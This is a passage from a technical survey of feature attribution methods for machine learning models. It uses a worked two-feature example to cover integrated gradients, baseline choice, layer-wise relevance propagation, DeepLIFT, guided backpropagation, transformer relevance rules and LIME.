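Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. If the input is (1, 0.5) and x2 is then measured in units half as large, the input becomes (1, 1), and symmetry requires the path to follow the diagonal. In the original units, this diagonal is the straight line to (1, 0.5). They prove that, among methods that use a single path without reversals, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

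Another of their theorems does not assume a path. It uses proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The running example depends only on x1 + x2, so proportionality and completeness give scores of 2/3 and 1/3. Proportionality makes sense if the features are sums of money that two people put into one investment. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that it makes less obvious sense for machine learning, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

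Researchers have proposed many other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important features first to reduce noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes some paths that gradually remove blur from an image and others that pass only through images a generative model could produce. The path it proposes adds the image's main structure before the detail and needs no generative model. According to Sarpong and Commey, the path variants they compare all keep completeness, so completeness is no reason to prefer one over another.

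### Choosing the baseline

The input and the model stay the same in every row of this table:

| Baseline | f at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four corners of the square, equally likely | 0.75 on average | 1/6 | 1/12 |

If 0 stands for black and 1 for white, switching from a black baseline to a white one removes all the credit. The last two rows differ, even though (0.5, 0.5) is the average of the four corners, because averaging the baselines before computing scores is a different calculation from averaging the scores for each baseline.

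In the second row, x2 scores zero because it equals its baseline value, which makes the factor xi − x'i zero whatever the slopes are. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in an image score zero for the same reason.

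Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero and carries no signal. The second condition matters because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. Using that image as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the attributions. For text, they replace each word's embedding with a vector of zeros. No real word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values.

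*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers several alternative baselines for images, each with its own drawback. The valid image farthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, so no pixel's attribution is forced to zero, but this baseline contains a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy of the input represents missing information more naturally, but pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit. Random noise isn't biased toward any colour, but some of its pixels may match the input by chance.

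Averaging over many baselines makes the attributions depend less on any one of them. Expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws a baseline x' from the training data and a random t between 0 and 1. It multiplies xi − x'i by the model's slope with respect to feature i at the point a fraction t of the way from x' to x, then averages over many draws. The method is complete. A feature gets zero from the baselines that share its value, but not necessarily from the rest. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for sampling by linking it to a weighting of points along a path. The analyst still has to decide which baselines to sample and with what probabilities.

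*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that having to name a baseline is an advantage because it makes the question explicit. For a weather model, one possible baseline is the average state of the atmosphere, but in a system with many variables, that state may never occur. Even a line between two real states can pass through physically meaningless ones. A model trained only on realistic states may have arbitrary slopes there, and integrated gradients includes those slopes in the scores.

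### Gradients of a softmax classifier

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit, as in the previous section, changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret let g be almost any function, so the gradient map of one logit can take almost any form.

Integrated gradients has the same problem. Because it is linear, adding g to every logit adds g's scores to each logit's scores. For the earlier model with logits 2x1 and 0, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), adding 5x2 to both logits changes the first logit's scores from (2, 0) to (2, 5). In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered a trained image network in this way and moved its logit-based heatmaps to an irrelevant corner, without changing its outputs or its probability-based heatmaps.

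A logit's gradient can be arbitrary, yet the maps from ordinary networks look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. Training networks to make this implicit model more accurate made their gradients better at identifying pixels the classifier could do without, and training them to make it less accurate made their gradients worse at this. If so, a clear map may show what the network has learned about the images in a class rather than how it tells the classes apart. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

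The shift does not change the gradient of a probability, but that gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is only 0.0099 when p = 0.99, so it nearly vanishes for confident predictions. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) therefore recommend probabilities mainly for path methods, which also use gradients from points where the model is less confident. The gradient of the difference between two logits is also unaffected by the shift and does not contain the factor p(1 − p).

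Experiments don't all favour probabilities. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), integration-based methods did better when they explained logits than when they explained probabilities. This is evidence about the benchmark's networks and doesn't rule out a shift in another network.

Even with the shift removed, nearly identical outputs can have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast ripple such as 0.01 × sin(1000x) to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This changes the value by at most 0.01 but the slope by up to 10. A ripple in one feature affects integrated gradients much less, because completeness limits the change in that feature's score to 0.02. But a ripple in two features can have a large effect. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000(x1 − x2)) to any model changes its output by at most 0.01. With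 baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x1 equals x2 all along the path, where the ripple is steepest, so the score of x1 rises by 10 and the score of x2 falls by 10. The completeness check cannot detect this, because the two changes cancel.

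## Passing relevance back layer by layer

Back-propagating the true slopes gives zeros at a saturated input, and the slopes are often noisy in deep networks. Several methods keep the single backward pass but replace the slopes with other rules. The best known are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and guided back-propagation. Their scores can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input.

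### Conservation and the relevance rules

LRP treats the output f(x) as the relevance of the output unit. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, until the relevance reaches the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method by a conservation constraint, which requires the relevance in every layer to add up to f(x).

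Many divisions meet this constraint, including unreasonable ones. Suppose a linear model adds contributions of 3 and −2 to get 1. Dividing the output in proportion to their absolute values gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, but the second feature gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

LRP therefore needs a rule for the division. Let ai be the activation of unit i and wij its weight into unit j. Unit i contributes zij = ai × wij, and unit j computes zj, the sum of these contributions plus its bias bj. The basic rule divides the relevance Rj in proportion to the contributions:

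relevance sent from j to i = (zij / zj) × Rj

A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, and it passes through ReLU unchanged. The shares that unit j passes to its inputs add up to 1 − bj/zj, where bj is the unit's bias and zj is its value before ReLU. The bias absorbs the rest, so relevance is conserved exactly only if the bias counts as an extra input.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zj is close to zero and the shares become huge. The other rules limit the size of the shares. In the table, zij⁺ is zij if positive and 0 otherwise, zij⁻ is the absolute value of zij if negative and 0 otherwise, and zj⁺ and zj⁻ are their totals, including the bias. The last column shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 between contributions of 5 and −4.99, with no bias.

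| Rule | Share of Rj sent to unit i | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | zij / zj | 500 and −499 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.1) | zij / (zj + ε × sign of zj) | 45.5 and −45.4 |
| Gamma (γ = 1), for activations ≥ 0 | (zij + γzij⁺) / (zj + γzj⁺) | 2.00 and −1.00 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | α × zij⁺/zj⁺ − β × zij⁻/zj⁻ | 2 and −1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 1, β = 0) | zij⁺/zj⁺ | 1 and 0 |

The epsilon rule gains stability by absorbing some of the relevance, here about 0.91 of the original 1. The gamma rule gives more weight to positive contributions, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Alpha-beta rules conserve relevance if α − β = 1 and the unit has both positive and negative contributions. If a unit has only positive contributions, it passes back α times its relevance.

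### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

In the running example, f = 1 − r, where r = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). The output unit has a bias of 1 and receives a contribution of −r. At (1, 0.5), r is 0, so the bias accounts for the whole output. The hidden unit receives a relevance of (0/1) × 1 = 0, so the inputs score (0, 0).

At (0.3, 0.2), r and f are both 0.5. The hidden unit receives a relevance of (−0.5/0.5) × 0.5 = −0.5. It passes (−0.3/0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.3 to x1 and, by the same rule, 0.2 to x2. The output bias receives 1 and the hidden bias −1, so the total relevance is still 0.5.

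At both inputs, the scores equal gradient times input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this always happens when ReLU is the only nonlinearity, leaving aside the small effect of ε. To see why, suppose that Rj equals aj times the slope of f with respect to aj. The basic rule then sends unit i

ai × wij × (aj / zj) × slope of f with respect to aj

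For ReLU, aj/zj equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The expression is therefore ai times one term of the chain rule, and the match also holds in the layer below. The match does not hold for other activation functions. For tanh at zj = 2, for example, aj/zj is 0.48 but the slope is 0.07.

Bach and colleagues also let an analyst return the bias's share to the inputs. Splitting each bias equally among a unit's inputs changes the scores at the input (1, 0.5) from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but the resulting scores can be very unstable. At (0.6, 0.41), the output is also 1, but the hidden sum is only −0.01 and the scores become 10 and −9.

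### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, measures how much the output changes when the input replaces a baseline, and divides that change among the input features. It runs the network on both and records the change Δ in every unit. In a weighted sum, input i contributes wi × Δxi, and the bias drops out because it doesn't change. At a nonlinearity, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. The multipliers combine by the chain rule, as slopes do.

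Between (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), the hidden sum falls from 1 to −0.5 and r falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier at the ReLU is −1/−1.5 = 2/3. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the overall multiplier is (−1) × 2/3 × (−1) = 2/3 for both features. The scores are 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 for x1 and 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 for x2.

In this example, the basic rule divides the output of 1, and the constant in the output layer accounts for all of it. DeepLIFT divides the increase from the baseline, which is also 1, but a constant can't contribute to that increase. The two methods agree for a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions output 0 at 0.

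DeepLIFT also avoids jumps in its scores. For a single unit ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10 when x passes 10, and the bias gets a compensating −10. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT's score for x rises continuously from 0.

With only one hidden unit, the Rescale rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients. In deeper networks it can break implementation invariance. Add the unit k = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2) to the running example and let

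f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − k)

In the unit square, k is positive only where x1 + x2 is at least 1 and the output has already reached its maximum, so f is unchanged. But k rises from 0 to 0.5 while its sum rises by 2.5, so its multiplier is 0.2. The outer ReLU's multiplier falls to 1/2. DeepLIFT now gives scores of 0.7 and 0.3, while integrated gradients still gives 2/3 and 1/3.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe another weakness of Rescale, which gives all the credit for min(x1, x2) to the smaller feature when the baseline is zero. Their alternative, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative changes separately and averages their effects over both orders in which they could occur. For min(x1, x2), it gives each feature half the credit, as Shapley values do.

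### Guided back-propagation

Guided back-propagation starts from the ordinary gradient but discards any negative signal that reaches a ReLU on the way back. In the running example, the slope of f with respect to r is −1, so the method discards the signal immediately. Both features therefore score 0 at every input, including (0.3, 0.2), where increasing either one raises the output.

Guided backpropagation became popular because its image maps are crisp. Nie, Zhang and Patel show in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that the crispness can come from copying the image. They start with a network that applies many small random filters to every patch of an image, followed by a ReLU and a dense layer with random weights. At each patch, the guided map adds up filters that responded to the patch, excluding any with negative weights.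 A random filter responds when it points in roughly the same direction as the patch, so averaging many of them approximately recovers the patch. With enough filters, the map looks like the input whichever class it is meant to explain. The plain gradient also includes filters with negative weights, which cancel the pattern and leave noise.

The theorem covers only random weights. For a trained image classifier, VGG-16, Nie and colleagues give an approximate argument that the convolutional layers remove some patches, such as those without edges, and that guided back-propagation recovers the rest. Their experiments fit this account. Across 10,000 images, changing which class the map was meant to explain altered guided maps much less than gradient maps. When a tiny perturbation made the network classify a panda as a busby, a kind of fur hat, the guided map barely changed.

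*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified back-propagation show the input information a network uses rather than a score for each input. If so, a bright edge in a map means the network used that edge, but doesn't show how much the edge contributed to a particular class.

### Rules that forget the later layers

Some relevance rules also produce nearly the same map for every class. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector.

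Suppose each layer has two units and passes relevance back using the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If all the relevance starts on the first unit, it becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and about (0.5002, 0.4998) after five. Starting on the second unit gives the same numbers in reverse. The starting point distinguishes one class from another, but after five layers it barely affects the result.

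If the rows are instead (2, −1) and (−1, 2), then after two layers the two starting points give (5, −4) and (−4, 5), which are easy to tell apart. Each column of both matrices adds up to 1, so both conserve relevance.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by starting from random relevance vectors in later layers and comparing the resulting vectors in earlier layers. They used 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 (another large image classifier), and a small six-layer network. For every modified rule they tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the vectors reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. On VGG-16, the α = 1, β = 0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

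The basic rule avoids convergence because it equals gradient times input in these networks, and the gradient's matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT avoids it because negative weights turn positive relevance negative and negative relevance positive, which mixes the two. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Negative entries do not always prevent convergence, however. The α = 2, β = 1 rule still converged in their tests, while sufficiently large values of α and β avoided convergence but gave noisy maps.

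Many analysts combine rules, using the basic rule in the final dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. With this combination on VGG-16, the later layers could make whole regions brighter or darker but could not highlight different details within a region. The problem is easy to miss when each image contains only one object. It may matter less in some applications, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details can be predictive by themselves.

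### Adapting the rules to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain operations that these rules don't cover. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys and applies a softmax to get attention weights A, then uses them to compute weighted sums of the values, O = A × V. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identify attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive rules for the softmax, the attention products and normalisation.

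**Attention products.** For a product u × v, gradient times input gives each factor the full value uv, so the scores add up to twice the output. AttnLRP gives each factor half. For the weight Aji, which token j puts on token i, the rule is

R(Aji) = Σp Aji × Vip × Rjp / (2Ojp + ε)

where p runs over the components of the value vector. This conserves relevance apart from ε, but the result can depend on the order of multiplication. Applied twice to (u × v) × w, halving gives the factors 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 of the relevance. For u × (v × w), it gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

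**Softmax.** A softmax over N zeros outputs 1/N for each, so it behaves as if it had a bias. Achtibat and colleagues found that forcing it to conserve relevance can cause severe numerical instability. They let an implicit bias absorb some of the relevance instead:

Ri = xi × (R'i − si × Σj R'j)

Here xi is an input to the softmax, si is the matching output, and R' is the relevance arriving from above. With inputs (2, 0) and R' = (1, 0), the rule gives (0.24, 0). Adding 1 to both inputs leaves the softmax's outputs unchanged but changes the relevance to (0.36, −0.12).

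Layer normalisation divides activations by a measure of their spread, so doubling them all hardly changes the result. The products of each activation and its slope therefore sum to nearly zero, and a linear approximation at the input would assign almost all the relevance to its bias term. AttnLRP instead passes relevance through the division unchanged, as Ali and colleagues had proposed.

For the remaining linear layers, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers, where the noise is more visible. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that gradient times input can implement AttnLRP's rules, with changes only to the products, normalisation and activation functions.

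Ali and colleagues' own method treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. This is simpler, but it gives a token no credit for determining where the model attends. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the encoding of token positions, which violates conservation.

### Results on language models

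Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by perturbing the input twice, once from the most relevant token to the least and once in reverse. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, and a random order scores about 0. For Llama 2-7b on Wikipedia text, gradient times input scored 0.18, integrated gradients scored 4.05, and a method that combines gradients with attention weights scored 9.79. Overall, they found AttnLRP more faithful than existing methods on Llama 2, the language model Flan-T5, and a vision transformer.

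*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes the rules easier to apply by attaching them to basic tensor operations, so that each new architecture doesn't need its own code. Its rules covered 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including all 1,787 in Llama 3.2 1B. This shows that the software can propagate relevance through these models, but not that the resulting scores are faithful.

To test faithfulness, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) zeroes out the highest-scoring tokens in one test and all the other tokens in another. If the scores are faithful, the model's probability for its answer should drop sharply in the first case and stay high in the second. The tests cover factual completion, question answering and sentiment analysis.

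*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a similar test to choose the rules. The models analyse gene activity in individual cells, and two of them build on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. For each architecture, the researchers masked genes in order of relevance and kept the most faithful combination of rules, rather than relying on theory alone.

Researchers also use relevance as one step in a larger method. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to look for neurons specialised in particular languages, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to compute token scores while a model is running.

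### Relevance propagation as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives both the gradient and the alpha-beta rules from two-player games. Play starts at the output and moves back through the network. At each unit, the current player either stops or moves to a unit in the layer below, and the turn passes to the other player if the move crosses a negative weight. A feature's score is the weighted total of paths that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the weighted total of those that reach it on the second player's turn.

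In the version called the Stopping Game, optimal play continues only through ReLUs that are on, and the scores equal the gradient. In the running example at (0.3, 0.2), the path from the output through the hidden unit to x1 crosses two negative weights of size 1, so the turn returns to the first player and the path counts as +1, which is the slope with respect to x1. At (1, 0.5), the hidden unit is off, so play stops there and both slopes are 0.

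In the Routing Game, players choose their moves at random but favour larger contributions. A temperature setting controls the strength of this preference, and at a temperature of 1 the game reproduces the alpha-beta rules in ReLU networks. Deep Taylor decomposition, an earlier theoretical justification for these rules, covered only α = 1 and β = 0.

This account lets researchers compare the paths as well as the final maps. After researchers randomised a network's weights, the distribution of paths was about as far from the original as in a fully random network, even when the maps still looked similar. The path distribution therefore contains information that is missing from the map.

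Defining the game differently also produces new attribution methods. On 565 test images, one such method, tuned for a vision transformer, scored 0.711 for placing relevance inside the labelled object, compared with 0.644 for the best existing method. But AttnLRP was better at identifying pixels whose removal changed the prediction, scoring 6.43 to the new method's 7.48 (lower is better). All these experiments used image models. The exact results apply to ReLU networks, and to transformers only when the attention pattern is held fixed.

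### What conservation proves

Conservation proves that the backward calculation accounts for the whole output, if the analyst includes what the biases and stabilisers absorb, but it does not prove that the relevance is divided correctly. A rule that sent all the relevance to x1 would also conserve it. At (1, 0.5), leaving the relevance with the bias gives attributions of (0, 0) and splitting the bias equally gives (1, 0), yet both account for the full output of 1.

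The guarantee is stronger for a ReLU network without biases. The basic rule's scores then add up to f(x), and because the network outputs 0 when every input is 0, they satisfy completeness relative to a zero baseline.

In a ReLU network, the basic rule's scores equal gradient times input, so dividing a feature's score by its value, if that isn't zero, gives the exact slope at x. This slope describes how the output responds to very small changes in that feature. Conservation alone doesn't determine that response, and the alpha-beta rules don't guarantee that the same division gives the slope.

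## Fitting a linear model around one input

Unlike back-propagation, which needs access to the inside of a network, a local linear fit needs only the model's outputs. It therefore also works for a random forest, or for a model that the analyst can reach only through a web service. The analyst queries the model at many inputs around x and fits a linear function, called the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the scores.

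### How LIME works

LIME is the best-known method of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Choose features that can be on or off, such as the words of a review or patches of similar pixels.
2. Generate masks at random. A mask z has a 1 for each feature that stays on and a 0 for each feature that goes off. LIME first draws how many features to keep, then which ones.
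3. Turn each mask into an input xz that the model accepts, by deleting words or greying out patches, and record the output f(xz). For a classifier, this is usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each sample a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and xz. The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear function g(z) = w0 + w1z1 + … + wnzn by minimising

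Σ π(z) × (f(xz) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the sampled masks, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations short enough to read, so they allowed at most K features to have non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly takes too long, so they selected features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to zero, and then refitted the linear model on those features by weighted least squares. A feature that isn't chosen gets a score of zero even if the original model uses it.

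Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers they had trained to use at most ten features for any input. LIME found more than 90% of those features. They also applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

In another experiment, they deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 participants suggested that the model might be using snow, and 10 trusted it. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Everyone judged the same bad model, so we don't know whether the explanations would also have reduced trust in a good one.

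The choice of features limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no set of patches explains the prediction, because the colour covers the whole image.

### The running example in different neighbourhoods

With two features there are only four masks, so we can query min(1, x1 + x2) at all of them. Switching a feature off sets it to its baseline value of 0. If every mask has the same weight and there is no penalty, each coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off. For x1 this is (1 + 1)/2 − (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75, and for x2 it is (1 + 0.5)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The constant is 0.125.

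| Mask | Input | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.125 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.875 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.125 |

If each feature instead changes by a real-valued amount of at most 0.2, x1 + x2 never falls below 1.1 and the model always outputs 1. The best linear function is then the constant 1, which fits perfectly and gives scores of (0, 0).

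Other neighbourhoods give other answers:

| Neighbourhood of (1, 0.5) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four masks, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Four masks, weight halved for each feature off | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Four masks, kernel width approaching 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Changes of at most 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole unit square, evenly sampled | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first three rows give the change in output when a feature goes from off to on, while the last two give slopes. Narrowing the kernel doesn't turn these changes into slopes, because even the masks closest to the input set a whole feature to zero.

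None of these fits is wrong. The fourth row suits someone asking about small changes, and the first suits someone asking what happens on average when a feature is removed. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the distribution of perturbed inputs as part of a method's definition, which a study should report.

The attributions in the first row satisfy completeness, but only because there are two features. For a model that outputs 1 when three features are all on and 0 otherwise, the same fit gives each feature 1/4, for a total of 3/4 instead of 1. KernelSHAP uses weights that make the coefficients equal Shapley values, which satisfy completeness.

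### What LIME computes when it has enough samples

For tables, LIME by default splits each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. It generates a sample by picking a random bin for every column and drawing a value from that bin. A feature counts as on if the sampled value lies in the same bin as the value in x.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what this procedure converges to without a penalty. If the model is linear and a feature has slope λ, its coefficient approaches

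λ × (mean value in x's bin − average of the mean values in the other bins)

The coefficient is proportional to the slope, but the other factor depends on the bins. For example, a feature might be spread evenly between −10 and 10 and have a value of 1 in x. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so the coefficient is 3.33λ. With five bins, x falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0, and the means of the others also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is.

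Kernel width has no effect on the explanation of a linear model in this setting. It does in the simpler version of LIME that the same researchers analysed in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), where a sample's weight depends on its actual distance from x. For the model 10x1 − 10x2, a kernel width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When the width was 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero.

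This happens because the kernel shifts the centre of the weighted samples. As the kernel narrows, the centre moves from near the average of the data to near x. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution and its value at x is 0.6, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. At a kernel width of about 0.88, the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the bin. The feature's weighted average is then the same inside and outside the bin, so there is no difference for the linear model to fit.

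For non-linear models, kernel width matters under the default settings too. In an experiment with a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg saw a coefficient change sign as the kernel widened. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory.

Their analysis also shows that, apart from sampling noise, the coefficients satisfy linearity, and a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero. But completeness fails because all inputs in the same combination of bins share one surrogate, which can't match the model's output at every one of them.

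Similar results exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the large-sample coefficients and shows that they are linear in the model. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

### A continuous LIME gives the same scores as SmoothGrad

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied C-LIME, a version of LIME without bins, masks, kernel weights or a penalty. It adds Gaussian noise to x, queries the model and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares. They proved that with enough samples C-LIME gives the same scores as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of x.

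When the noise is independent across features with variance σ², the least-squares slope for feature i is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by σ². For Gaussian noise, this covariance equals σ² times the average slope of f, by Stein's lemma, so the σ² cancels and the least-squares slope equals the average slope. At (1, 0.5) in the running example, with σ = 0.2, both are about 0.04 for each feature.

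Stein's lemma doesn't hold for a model whose output jumps. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 at x, as it might in a decision tree. The slope is zero wherever it exists, so SmoothGrad returns 0, but C-LIME with σ = 0.2 returns about 2. ReLU networks have no jumps, so the lemma holds for them.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give similar scores to nearby inputs when the number of samples is large. The guarantee gets weaker as the model gets steeper or the noise gets smaller. SmoothGrad needs fewer samples than C-LIME. The number that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME.

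### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extended this idea to eight methods. Each fits a linear function to the model, but they differ in where they sample and in what the function has to match. One of the eight is occlusion, which switches off one feature at a time and records the drop in output.

| Method | Samples | What the linear function matches |
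|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | x times a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | x times a random number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Masks, with closer ones weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
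| Occlusion | One feature off at a time | Drops in output |

Matching a linear model's slope to a set of the network's gradients gives their average, because the mean is the single vector closest to them in squared distance. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation don't fit this scheme because they can break implementation invariance. Guided back-propagation doesn't fit either.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate can achieve over the whole input domain. Then for any surrogate, however well it fits around x, there is another neighbourhood of x where its largest error is at least d. The neighbourhood used in the proof is the straight line from x to the input where the surrogate's error is largest.

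Every linear function differs from the running example by at least 0.25 somewhere in the unit square. The constant 1 fits perfectly near (1, 0.5) but is off by 1 at the baseline. Another linear function stays within 1/6 of the example everywhere on the line between those two points.

The theorem holds for any kind of model, surrogate and domain, and requires only that the measure of error be zero exactly when the surrogate and the model agree. But the bad neighbourhood may include changes to the input far larger than any the analyst cares about. The theorem is also trivial when the model itself belongs to the class of surrogates, because d is then zero. It rules out a single explanation that is best for every purpose, so the analyst has to specify a neighbourhood first.

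*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common local explanations are uninformative if the user makes no assumptions about the model, or only weak ones. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

For choosing a method, Han and colleagues propose a sanity check: if the model is itself linear, the method should recover it. Their advice depends on the type of data:

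- For continuous features, use gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and the mask methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.
- For on-off features, use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.
- For features with several discrete values, none of the eight is suitable, and the analyst should design a new method with suitable perturbations.

Masks can miss much of a continuous feature's effect. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so switching the feature on and off suggests that it does nothing. A neural network is rarely linear over the region of interest, and passing the check doesn't show that a method will approximate the network well.

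The neighbourhood also affects how methods score in tests. Han and colleagues perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much a life-expectancy model's predictions changed. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and the mask methods did best when the perturbation set those features to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise.

### Sampling noise, impossible inputs and poor fit

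LIME's scores depend on which samples it draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. The simplest check is to repeat the fit with different random seeds and look at the spread of the scores. In the running example, fitting to n randomly drawn masks gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25/√n. With 100 masks that is 0.025, or a tenth of x2's score.

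*GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that is guaranteed to be enough, but that number includes a factor of 2^(4n) for n features, which is about a trillion for ten features. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number by another 160,000. In practice, far fewer samples can be enough. Ten features have only 1,024 masks, so if each mask corresponds to a single input, querying them all removes the sampling noise.

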